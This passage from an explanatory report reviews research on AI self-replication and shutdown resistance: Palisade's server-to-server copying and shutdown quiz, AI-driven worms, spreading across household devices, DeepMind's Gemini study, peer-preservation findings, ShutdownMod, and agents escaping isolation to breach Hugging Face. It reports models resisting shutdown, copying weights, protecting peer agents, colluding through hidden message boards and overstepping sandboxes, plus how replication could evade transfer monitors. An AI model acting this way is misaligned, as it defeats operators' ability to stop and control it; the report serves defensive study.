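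Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when it faced only the hardest versions. This score, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

which passes 50 per cent when p is only about 6.7 per cent. A model could therefore clear the bar on a task that it fails 93 times in 100. This is a sensible standard for a task that an agent can retry all night, but a poor one where the first failure alerts somebody, as a rejected identity check might.

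UK AISI, as the institute is known, tests the tasks separately because a model that can't do them all probably can't replicate, if replication requires every one. It doesn't claim that a model that passes every task could complete the whole sequence. Testing the tasks separately is also safer, since the model can work in a sealed environment with simulated payment companies and cloud providers. But a model that gets past a simulated bank may still fail with a real one.

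Air and colleagues cite the institute's later figures, which show success on its replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. A 2025 model's chance of replicating could still be well below 60 per cent. If replication took one task from each of the four domains, and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4).

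### Two models with the same success rate

In all of these tests, researchers ask a model to replicate itself or to carry out part of the process. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models an ordinary job in which some copying made sense, then counted the copies.

Each agent ran a question-answering service on a cluster, a group of machines whose software can start or stop copies of a program on request. It had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose and fell. The instructions never mentioned replication, but the agent could start more copies of its own service with one standard command. Two extra copies were enough. Each model had ten trials:

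| Model | Trials with any new copy | Trials with too many | New copies in all ten trials | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 10 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 10 | 10 | 44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 38 | 0.55 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 32 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 | 11 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but Claude made exactly the two copies it needed each time, while Qwen always made more and averaged 6.6. A test that recorded only success would rate them as equally dangerous, because it wouldn't measure whether a model stops at the right number of copies. The packaging firm's manager would want to know that about buyer-0.

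Zhang and colleagues calculate a risk score by multiplying the replication success rate by the average of two numbers: the share of trials with too many copies, and the total number of copies rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published scores imply that the rescaled count is already near its maximum at 27 copies, so the risk score hardly distinguishes 27 copies from 66. A model can also score low because it is bad at its job. Llama 3.1 70B scored zero, but it restored the service in only four of ten trials.

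GPT-4o's result deserves more attention than its middling score suggests. It made too many copies in only one of its ten trials, but if it made at most two in each of the other nine, that one trial must account for at least 20 of its 38 copies. A cap on copies is a simple precaution against an agent that usually behaves well but occasionally copies itself this many times.

More than half of the 21 models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. That phrase may overstate the case, because an agent can make too many copies without wanting to survive, just as a cautious engineer might add too many servers to a website that keeps slowing down. Starting a copy here also took only one permitted command on machines that the operator already controlled. But whether an agent overshoots from poor judgement or from some aim of its own, the bill is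 the same and the manager has just as many copies to shut down.

In another version of the task, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Qwen3 32B still copied itself in 90 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most restrained model in the table, again made two copies in each of its ten trials. The instructions conflicted, since the agents could hardly fix the service without using resources, but an agent in that position could stop and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 apparently chose to copy itself instead. An instruction is therefore a weak substitute for a quota, even with a model that otherwise scales carefully.

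Reasoning before acting seemed to help. With it, Qwen3 32B made too many copies in eight of ten trials instead of all ten, and Qwen3 8B in five instead of seven. A difference of two trials in ten is small enough to be luck, though both models improved.

### Copying under threat

If an agent copied itself to escape shutdown, that would be a clearer sign that it had an aim of its own. Zhang and colleagues also ran the traffic task with a shutdown threat in the instructions. None of the four models with published results copied itself more often with the threat than without it. Replication fell from 90 to 30 per cent for o4-mini and from 100 per cent to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 100 per cent and Qwen3 32B fell to 90. In a second setting, where agents had to keep a service running under threat of termination, Qwen3 32B again had a risk score above 0.70.

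Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, returned to the question in February with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The report covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It adds a test for runaway use of resources and survival-driven behaviour when resources are short and the threat of termination persists.

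It is hard to establish that an agent copied itself for self-preservation. Suppose a manager tells buyer-0 to keep the ordering service running, and then a fault threatens to end buyer-0's process. Starting a copy elsewhere keeps the service up, as she asked. Before calling this self-preservation, a researcher would need to test a version in which the job doesn't require the agent to keep running, for example one where the manager says that another program has taken over the orders. If the agent still makes a copy, the job no longer explains why.

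Some experiments have tested whether models copy themselves without being asked. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after the researchers trained it on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the comparison condition it did so in 0.5 per cent. The same review notes that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempt at replication in its evaluations. Models can therefore show the inclination in situations designed to elicit it, but there is little sign of it otherwise. This may change as developers train agents for longer tasks, which give them more reason to avoid being stopped.

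### From one server to the next

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence at once. In a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there, then gave it no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5 122B instead. The 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest in the study, therefore measures how often it broke into a vulnerable server and got a different model running there, not how often it copied itself.

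| Model | Runs (refused) | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 124 (77) | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31 (0) | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 59 (11) | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 (0) | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 (6) | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 (4) | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

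The percentages leave out refusals. With refusals included, Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 9 of 124 runs, or 7 per cent. This lower figure is more relevant to someone who types in a single request, because the model will often refuse it. The higher one is more relevant to someone who has the weights and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Refusals also varied with the wording of the prompt and from server to server. Qwen3.5 122B refused in none of 114 runs at the second server but in 327 of 421 at the third.

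The Claude rows show that almost all of the improvement between May 2025 and February 2026 was in installing software. Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but nearly always failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large file and get a model to start. Opus 4.5 usually moved the file but seldom got a working copy, and Opus 4.6 generally did both. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve models' ability to install software, so they can't easily hold it back for safety's sake.

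Much of Qwen3.5 122B's trouble came from a design that handed the copying to a second agent. The first agent took control of the server 30 times but launched the second only 15 times. A better harness might recover many of those lost runs without changing the model.

With samples this small, the ranking of the Qwen models is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6 27B and about 10 to 33 per cent for the larger Qwen3.5 122B, so the two overlap. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

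Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They saved the state of a server after a successful run, started new runs from it, and directed the copied Qwen3.5 122B at a second server and later a third. It succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second and 6 per cent at the third, again without refusals. A chain with only one attempt at each of the three servers would get through all of them about once in 900 tries. Outside the experiment, however, copies could try each step repeatedly, and a failed attempt would do little to hinder them if nobody noticed.

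In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B was given one prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the run while the last copy was still working. This shows that such a chain can cross several cloud companies and legal systems, but not how often one would succeed.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public library of models instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. The source of a copy's files therefore doesn't reliably identify its parent, so the provenance record has to show which agent started the copy.

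### How easy the servers were

Air and colleagues state that each server had a single planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and none of the layers of protection that a company would normally add. They also state that each server kept the password for the whole machine where real web applications rarely keep it. They told the agent which server to attack and made sure that server had the expensive processors and disk space the copy would need.

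Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find such a server itself. The study didn't test this step, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Only a small share of publicly accessible internet servers have suitable processors.

The copies also never had to pay for anything. Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run the smaller Qwen models at one to two dollars an hour. A copy renting its hardware legitimately would have to earn 24 to 48 dollars a day to keep running, and about twice that to support one child copy as well. It is much less clear whether an agent can earn this much month after month than whether it can install a model. An agent that steals computing power doesn't need to earn the rent, as the next experiment shows.

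### A worm that runs on stolen machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm whose agents plan a separate attack for each machine they encounter. The worm runs an open-weight model on some of the machines it has taken over, so its operator pays nothing extra for each new infection. A spending cap therefore wouldn't stop it from spreading, and it has no account that a model provider could close.

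*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 15 seven-day experiments with a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its longest lineages reached seven generations.

People had done much of the work beforehand. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, notes that the harness came with ready-made functions for each stage of spreading. The network was also deliberately vulnerable. The worm did not conceal its activity, which probably makes it easier to catch than a criminal's version.

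The figure of 20.4 is also not directly comparable with Palisade's results, because some infected machines ran the model while others only extended the worm's reach and relied on a model elsewhere. This helps defenders slightly, since shutting down the machines that run the model should leave the others without instructions.

### Television boxes and a much larger helper

The October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examines whether replication needs expensive processors. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Such a population might take days to double, but nobody could switch it off from one place.

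Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each supporting part of the claim. In one, a model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists some of these types, including Apple computers, server processors and a PC with a powerful graphics card, so the result doesn't show that the model can run on eight kinds of household device.

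Another experiment did use cheap devices, spreading Google's Gemma 4 26B over 15 television boxes that cost about 55 dollars each, because the model was too big for one. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token email would take about 21 minutes. Setting up a model on new hardware takes many more tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that the company estimates 28 to 51 hours for the nine-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma.

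The most complete test of spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent started on one and tried to set up a model on all the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The researchers had left access to the machines open and, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, had also removed some security steps.

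In this test, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on the imitation devices rather than copying itself, because the devices were far too small for it. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. No smaller open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Turning off GLM-5.2's server would have left eight small models, but on this evidence they could not have spread further.

The only test that completed the sequence had a central point that could be shut off. Zhou and Freeman warn about a later system, in which a model small enough to fit on the device is also good enough to do the spreading. They say that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times that size.

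They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. According to Tom's Hardware, the projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks. General ability is a reasonable starting point, but it may be a loose guide to replication. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 85 runs without a refusal, while Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, did so in 6 of 37. A small model could match GLM-5.2's average score and still be better or worse at long chains of technical work.

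Tom's Hardware is sceptical for other reasons. It argues that two million infected boxes would provide only about as much computing as 40 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, and that infecting them all would take some 6,300 years of agents' work. The first point is fair, because such a population would be poorly suited to running a powerful AI. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the copies would work in parallel. If their number doubled every two days, one copy could become two million in six weeks, though this optimistically assumes that every copy keeps finding new devices and nobody removes any. Moving files of several gigabytes between household devices would also create a lot of unusual traffic.

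When each generation passed its notes on to the next, the nine-billion-parameter model's rate of successful set-ups rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study. The weights stayed the same. A tester who measured only the first generation before release would have underestimated how often later generations succeeded, and a version record that covered weights but not memory would have shown no change.

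### Copying an agent without its model

GLM-5.2 controlled the spread from a separate server, but an agent might not need its original weights at all. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that the character of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, comes from a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to another machine and run them there with whatever model is available. Qwen3.5 122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much, so a monitor that looks for very large transfers would miss the text files.

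Experiments on copying weights don't measure the risk from copied personalities. A personality is easier to copy than weights, but the copy is also easier to stop, at least if it relies on a commercial model, because the provider can close the account it uses. If it relies on an open-weight model run by someone else, they can cut off its access. In both cases, the operator should record each new agent started this way as a new copy, even if few files were moved.

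### The February judgement and defended systems

In February 2026, before Palisade's and Anthropic's studies, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. That judgement predates the evidence that models can copy themselves from machine to machine. Claude Opus 4.6, which Palisade found much better than its predecessor at installing a model, came out that same month.

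The judgement still looks reasonable, since the researchers could switch the machines off in all these experiments. Outside a laboratory, copies would also have to find hardware, keep it, and survive attempts to remove them. Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic have shown that some of the necessary skills exist, but their tests provide little information about the rest.

Ordinary defences could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose a real server had four protective layers, and each independently stopped half of all attacks. An agent that succeeded 81 per cent of the time on an unprotected server would then succeed about 5 per cent of the time. It could still expect one success for every 20 servers it tried, so slowing down attempts is nearly as useful as blocking them. This example is hypothetical, and real layers might not work independently. A weak agent might always fail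 at the first layer, while a strong one might get through all four in the same way.

Agents may replicate faster than companies can detect them. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, compared with the median of ten days they cite for companies to detect an intrusion. They list signs that could reveal a copy sooner, such as large file transfers, unusual processor use and new model servers, but these signs appear every day at firms that work with AI. A firm that already keeps a list of its own authorised copies can detect others more easily, because it can treat any model server missing from the list as suspicious.

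*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that familiar defences would still interrupt the spread of the worm in the experiment: dividing a network into sealed parts, cancelling passwords, isolating infected machines and repairing known weaknesses.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about a model acting unprompted. The experiments support that ranking for now, since models' skill has risen quickly and unprompted attempts remain rare. A model's own inclination also matters less than it might seem, because a criminal can tell it to try with a single prompt.

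## Experiments on whether models allow shutdown

Thornley's theorem does not establish whether any real model resists being switched off. Researchers have tested this since 2025, usually by telling a model partway through a task that it will be shut down and recording what it does next. The results depend heavily on the instructions. In one version of the leading experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 interfered with its shutdown in about 90% of runs, but it never did so after the researchers added a request to allow shutdown.

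### An arithmetic quiz with a shutdown notice

That experiment comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the server-to-server copying tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a few easy maths problems in an isolated test environment, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. It could make the request and leave the quiz unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

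A run counted as resistance only if the model got past the shutdown and then answered more problems. Failed attempts to interfere counted as compliance, so the resistance rates probably understate how often models tried.

With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been given a job and no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The runs in which the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown are more informative:

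| Model | Where the instruction was, and how strong | Runs with resistance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User's message, basic | 0% | 0–0.4% |
| o3 | User's message, basic | 2% | 1–3% |
| Grok 4 | User's message, basic | 72% | 69–75% |
| Grok 4 | User's message, applies even if it interrupts the task | 67% | 64–70% |
| Grok 4 | User's message, overrides every other instruction | 2% | 1–3% |
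| o4-mini | System prompt, applies even if it interrupts the task | 23.4% | 20.9–26.1% |
| Grok 4 | System prompt | 97% | 96–98% |

The last two intervals are Palisade's own. The others are estimates that assume 1,000 runs per condition, the number in BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication project. Schlatter and colleagues' abstract gives 97 per cent as the highest rate under an explicit instruction but does not name the model. A post on a personal blog, tianpan.co's *When Your AI Agent Chooses Blackmail Over Shutdown* (2026), attributes that rate to Grok and says it rose from 93 per cent when the instruction was put in the system prompt.

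The system prompt is standing text that a developer places before the conversation, and models are generally trained to give it more weight than a user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for the packaging firm, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about stopping.

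Thorstad argues that one study of one harmless task can't support broad conclusions, and he is right. He also argues that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. That holds for the user-message results in the table, but o4-mini still resisted in almost a quarter of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt. BlueDot repeated that condition and found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs, with an interval of 8 to 22 per cent. This is somewhat lower than Palisade's figure, though the intervals overlap.

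### Gemini 2.5 Pro under clearer instructions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a closely related experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do. The team built its own version of the quiz and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after the shutdown notice.

It also used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the request that triggered the shutdown. Trying to save its answers or submit them early counted as a failure. With no advance instruction, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. It did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent, and the figure isn't comparable with Palisade's rates for Grok.

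When the team warned Gemini in advance that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, its reasoning referred to a need to finish the problems or at least avoid losing its work. The team then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and compliance reached 100 per cent.

Besides the priority rule, that last revision included an instruction to keep requesting problems. The team added it because Gemini sometimes issued no command at all, apparently taking this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from explaining how to comply, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the priority rule.

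The clarified text also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. BlueDot adapted it to Palisade's own environment and measure, and o4-mini's resistance fell to zero in 100 runs. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.4 per cent.)

Palisade's own clarifications had not eliminated resistance. They also worked less well than the DeepMind team's clarifications when that team tried them in its environment, so the wording explains at least part of the difference between the studies. The choice of models may explain more of it, because the DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most when Palisade strengthened its instructions.

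### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

One explanation for these results is self-preservation, meaning that the models prefer to keep running. The other is that the models were told both to answer every problem and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible, and they put the answers first.

The best evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance is a control in which the DeepMind team kept the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini then complied in every run. If they had resisted earlier because they wanted to go on existing, they should still have resisted after finishing a maths quiz. In another version, the team kept the clear priority rule but told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. This second result is weaker than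 it looks, because a model that suspects a test has little reason to believe the threat.

Ambiguity doesn't easily explain all the results, though. The system prompt in BlueDot's replication fairly clearly instructed o4-mini to allow a shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 67 per cent of runs under a similar clarification. A reader of the DeepMind post made the same objection, arguing that a person taking a maths quiz who had been told to let someone take their pen would hardly hide it.

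One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. The problems are trivially easy and the warning is dramatic, so the model may conclude that getting round the warning is the real puzzle. Gemini's reasoning gives this some support. Without advance instructions, the possibility that the warning was part of the real challenge appeared in its reasoning in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs (about 31 per cent of all runs). When the team told Gemini in advance to comply, fewer runs were non-compliant, but the possibility appeared in 89 per cent of them (about 14 per cent of all runs).

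Commenters on the post also disagreed about a question that rewording the quiz could not settle. One argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what safety researchers have long predicted, since staying on is useful for almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the model's reason to stay on but doesn't remove it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a capable model might find. A DeepMind researcher replied that protecting a task someone has just assigned is different from wanting to survive from one task to the next. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can also tell it which goals come first.

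The two mainly disagree about whether operators can keep setting that order as models take on longer work. The quiz is good evidence that models protect an unfinished task, but poor evidence that they have a lasting wish to survive. The DeepMind team itself says that neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation. A better test, suggested by one commenter, would give a model its goal through training instead of a prompt. A member of the team expected stronger resistance in that case.

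### Why the cause matters less to an operator

If buyer-2 keeps emailing suppliers after the manager tells it to stop, the firm owes the same money whether buyer-2 was protecting itself or trying to finish the packaging job. The DeepMind team calls its findings evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and a working off switch is needed for that kind of harm too.

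The cause matters for repairs because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding. The manager should write that a stop order outranks the packaging job and explain how to obey one. But the DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and an agent that edits its own instructions may shorten or drop them.

Even a low rate of interference with shutdown matters when a system has many copies. Suppose each of 60 copies has a 2 per cent chance of interfering, the rate that Grok 4 showed under the strongest instruction. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one interferes is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 per cent. Copies with the same weights probably don't behave independently, so they might all comply or many might fail together, and the manager would have trouble planning for either.

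### When one agent can stop another

In the quiz, a model made a decision about its own shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 paper by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, examines whether agents interfere with the shutdown of other agents. According to Financial Express, the 17 models tested did so in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs.

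The press coverage does not explain the control condition, so it is unclear what that gap measures. If the control runs had only one agent, the gap would measure the effect of having other agents present. If they had a group of agents but no real shutdown, it would measure the agents' response to the shutdown. It is therefore too early to conclude that putting agents in groups makes interference four and a half times as likely. The average over 17 models may also hide large differences between them, since the rates Palisade found under a single instruction ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

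etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade report, says that the researchers gave the agents no task to finish before the shutdown and told them only to explore their surroundings. Interference was still common, so unfinished work, which seems to explain the quiz results, can't explain these runs. Agents interfered more when the shutdown seemed final and when more agents were involved, and less when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to them. Directly prohibiting interference reduced it but didn't end it.

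This looks more like preservation than anything in the quiz. But giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the interference almost completely, which would be odd if they cared much about one another. Agents with nothing to do except explore may have treated the shutdown mechanism as the most interesting thing to investigate, much as Gemini sometimes took its notice for a puzzle. Presenting shutdown as routine also reduced interference considerably. Interference rose again when the assigned task itself triggered the shutdown.

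Earlier experiments had found similar effects when other models were present. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz saw models sabotage the shutdown of other models without being asked, and named the behaviour "peer preservation". *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a controlled comparison of four models in which the presence of a peer alone made some, but not all, of them more protective of themselves. The rate of self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The paper also lists full compliance among the patterns it found.

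*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in theory, that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group. The packaging firm should give the job of shutting down buyer-2 to the cloud provider and the gateway, or to a simple program with no model in it, rather than to buyer-0. This recommendation doesn't depend on the theory or on the exact rates.

### Newer models and stop requests they can check

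In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models more recent than those in Palisade's quiz, although their method is too different to count as a replication. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a stop request and see how a model responds. There is no shutdown mechanism for the model to tamper with.

The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Combining 50 recordings from each source with six kinds of stop request, ten positions and seven models gave 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. The signature check matters because a real agent may read a forged stop request in a file or a web page, which it should ignore.

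Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6 per cent of those on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent of those on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check, and planted a false stop request in the data that agents read during 32 Terminal-Bench runs per model. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop, no check |
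|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 would appear fairly resistant to shutdown in a test without a signature check. With the check, it complied in every Terminal-Bench test and in all but 0.1 per cent of those on SWE-bench. It also almost never obeyed a planted request, so much of its apparent resistance may have been reasonable caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily for almost anyone. If buyer-1 behaved that way, the manager could stop it easily, but so could a supplier whose document contained a line telling it to stop work. Signed stop orders would let an agent obey the manager while making it hard for others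 to interrupt.

Of the SWE-chat responses that failed to comply, 60.8 per cent came after the harness had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. In one, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. This resembles the unfinished quiz, although Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason doesn't establish its motivation.

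Without the signature check, agents on both benchmarks failed to comply most often when a warning said that 95 per cent of their token budget was gone, even though it also told them to stop at once. In some responses from the main tests, the agent treated this warning as a reason to hurry. Ye and Tan recommend telling agents their budgets, which may help them plan, but an agent close to its cap may speed up.

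Operators could easily miss this kind of failure. On the benchmarks, only 17 and 29 per cent of the non-compliant responses formally postponed or refused the stop. Most of the others issued the next command for the task. An alarm triggered only by refusals would not go off in those cases, so operators have to check for continued activity.

The low rates for the newest models don't show that they would do better in Palisade's quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always agreed to stop when asked, but in ShutdownMod it had no way to do what GPT-5 had done in the quiz.

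### Stops out of reach and tests that models recognise

Palisade put the shutdown mechanism where the model could interfere with it, which few operators need to do. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the surrounding program executes it. If the gateway has stopped accepting buyer-2's requests and the cloud provider is ending its machine, a refusal from buyer-2 doesn't prevent the shutdown. The experimental rates suggest how often an operator might need such an outside stop, but they don't measure whether it would work.

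Someone still has to order an external shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their tests. A model's agreement to stop also doesn't show that its process ended permanently. ShutdownMod records a model's response to one request and blocks any task commands the model proposes, so nothing is running that could continue.

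Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that expects people to be watching might behave unusually well. Gemini's reasoning in the quiz suggests that a model might also behave worse, since taking the notice for a puzzle could give it a reason to get round the notice.

Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how recognisable their tests were by asking two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. The SWE-chat recordings averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, so the request was a strong clue. But the judges also gave a reference set of genuine deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so they weren't very good at recognising real work. Their scores also can't show whether Kimi K3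 or Fable 5 took the request for a test when reading it in the middle of a job.

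## What real incidents show about records, limits and stops

Every agent in the shutdown experiments received a stop order, but in most of the incidents that AI developers and one government institute disclosed in 2026, nobody gave one for days or weeks. The people in charge either hadn't noticed the problem or had noticed it and let the run continue. The published accounts contain little about agents resisting a stop order. For each case, the useful questions are what the operator recorded, which limit failed or held, how long detection took, and what ended the activity.

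### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The isolation failed, and agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

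The warning signs began in the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and agents had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a later incident, on 5 July, didn't know how significant the messages were.

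On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of an internal service that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, and responders found the takeover only after the agents overloaded the service late on 4 July. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

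Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board from the evening of 8 July onwards. By the end of 13 July, those 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

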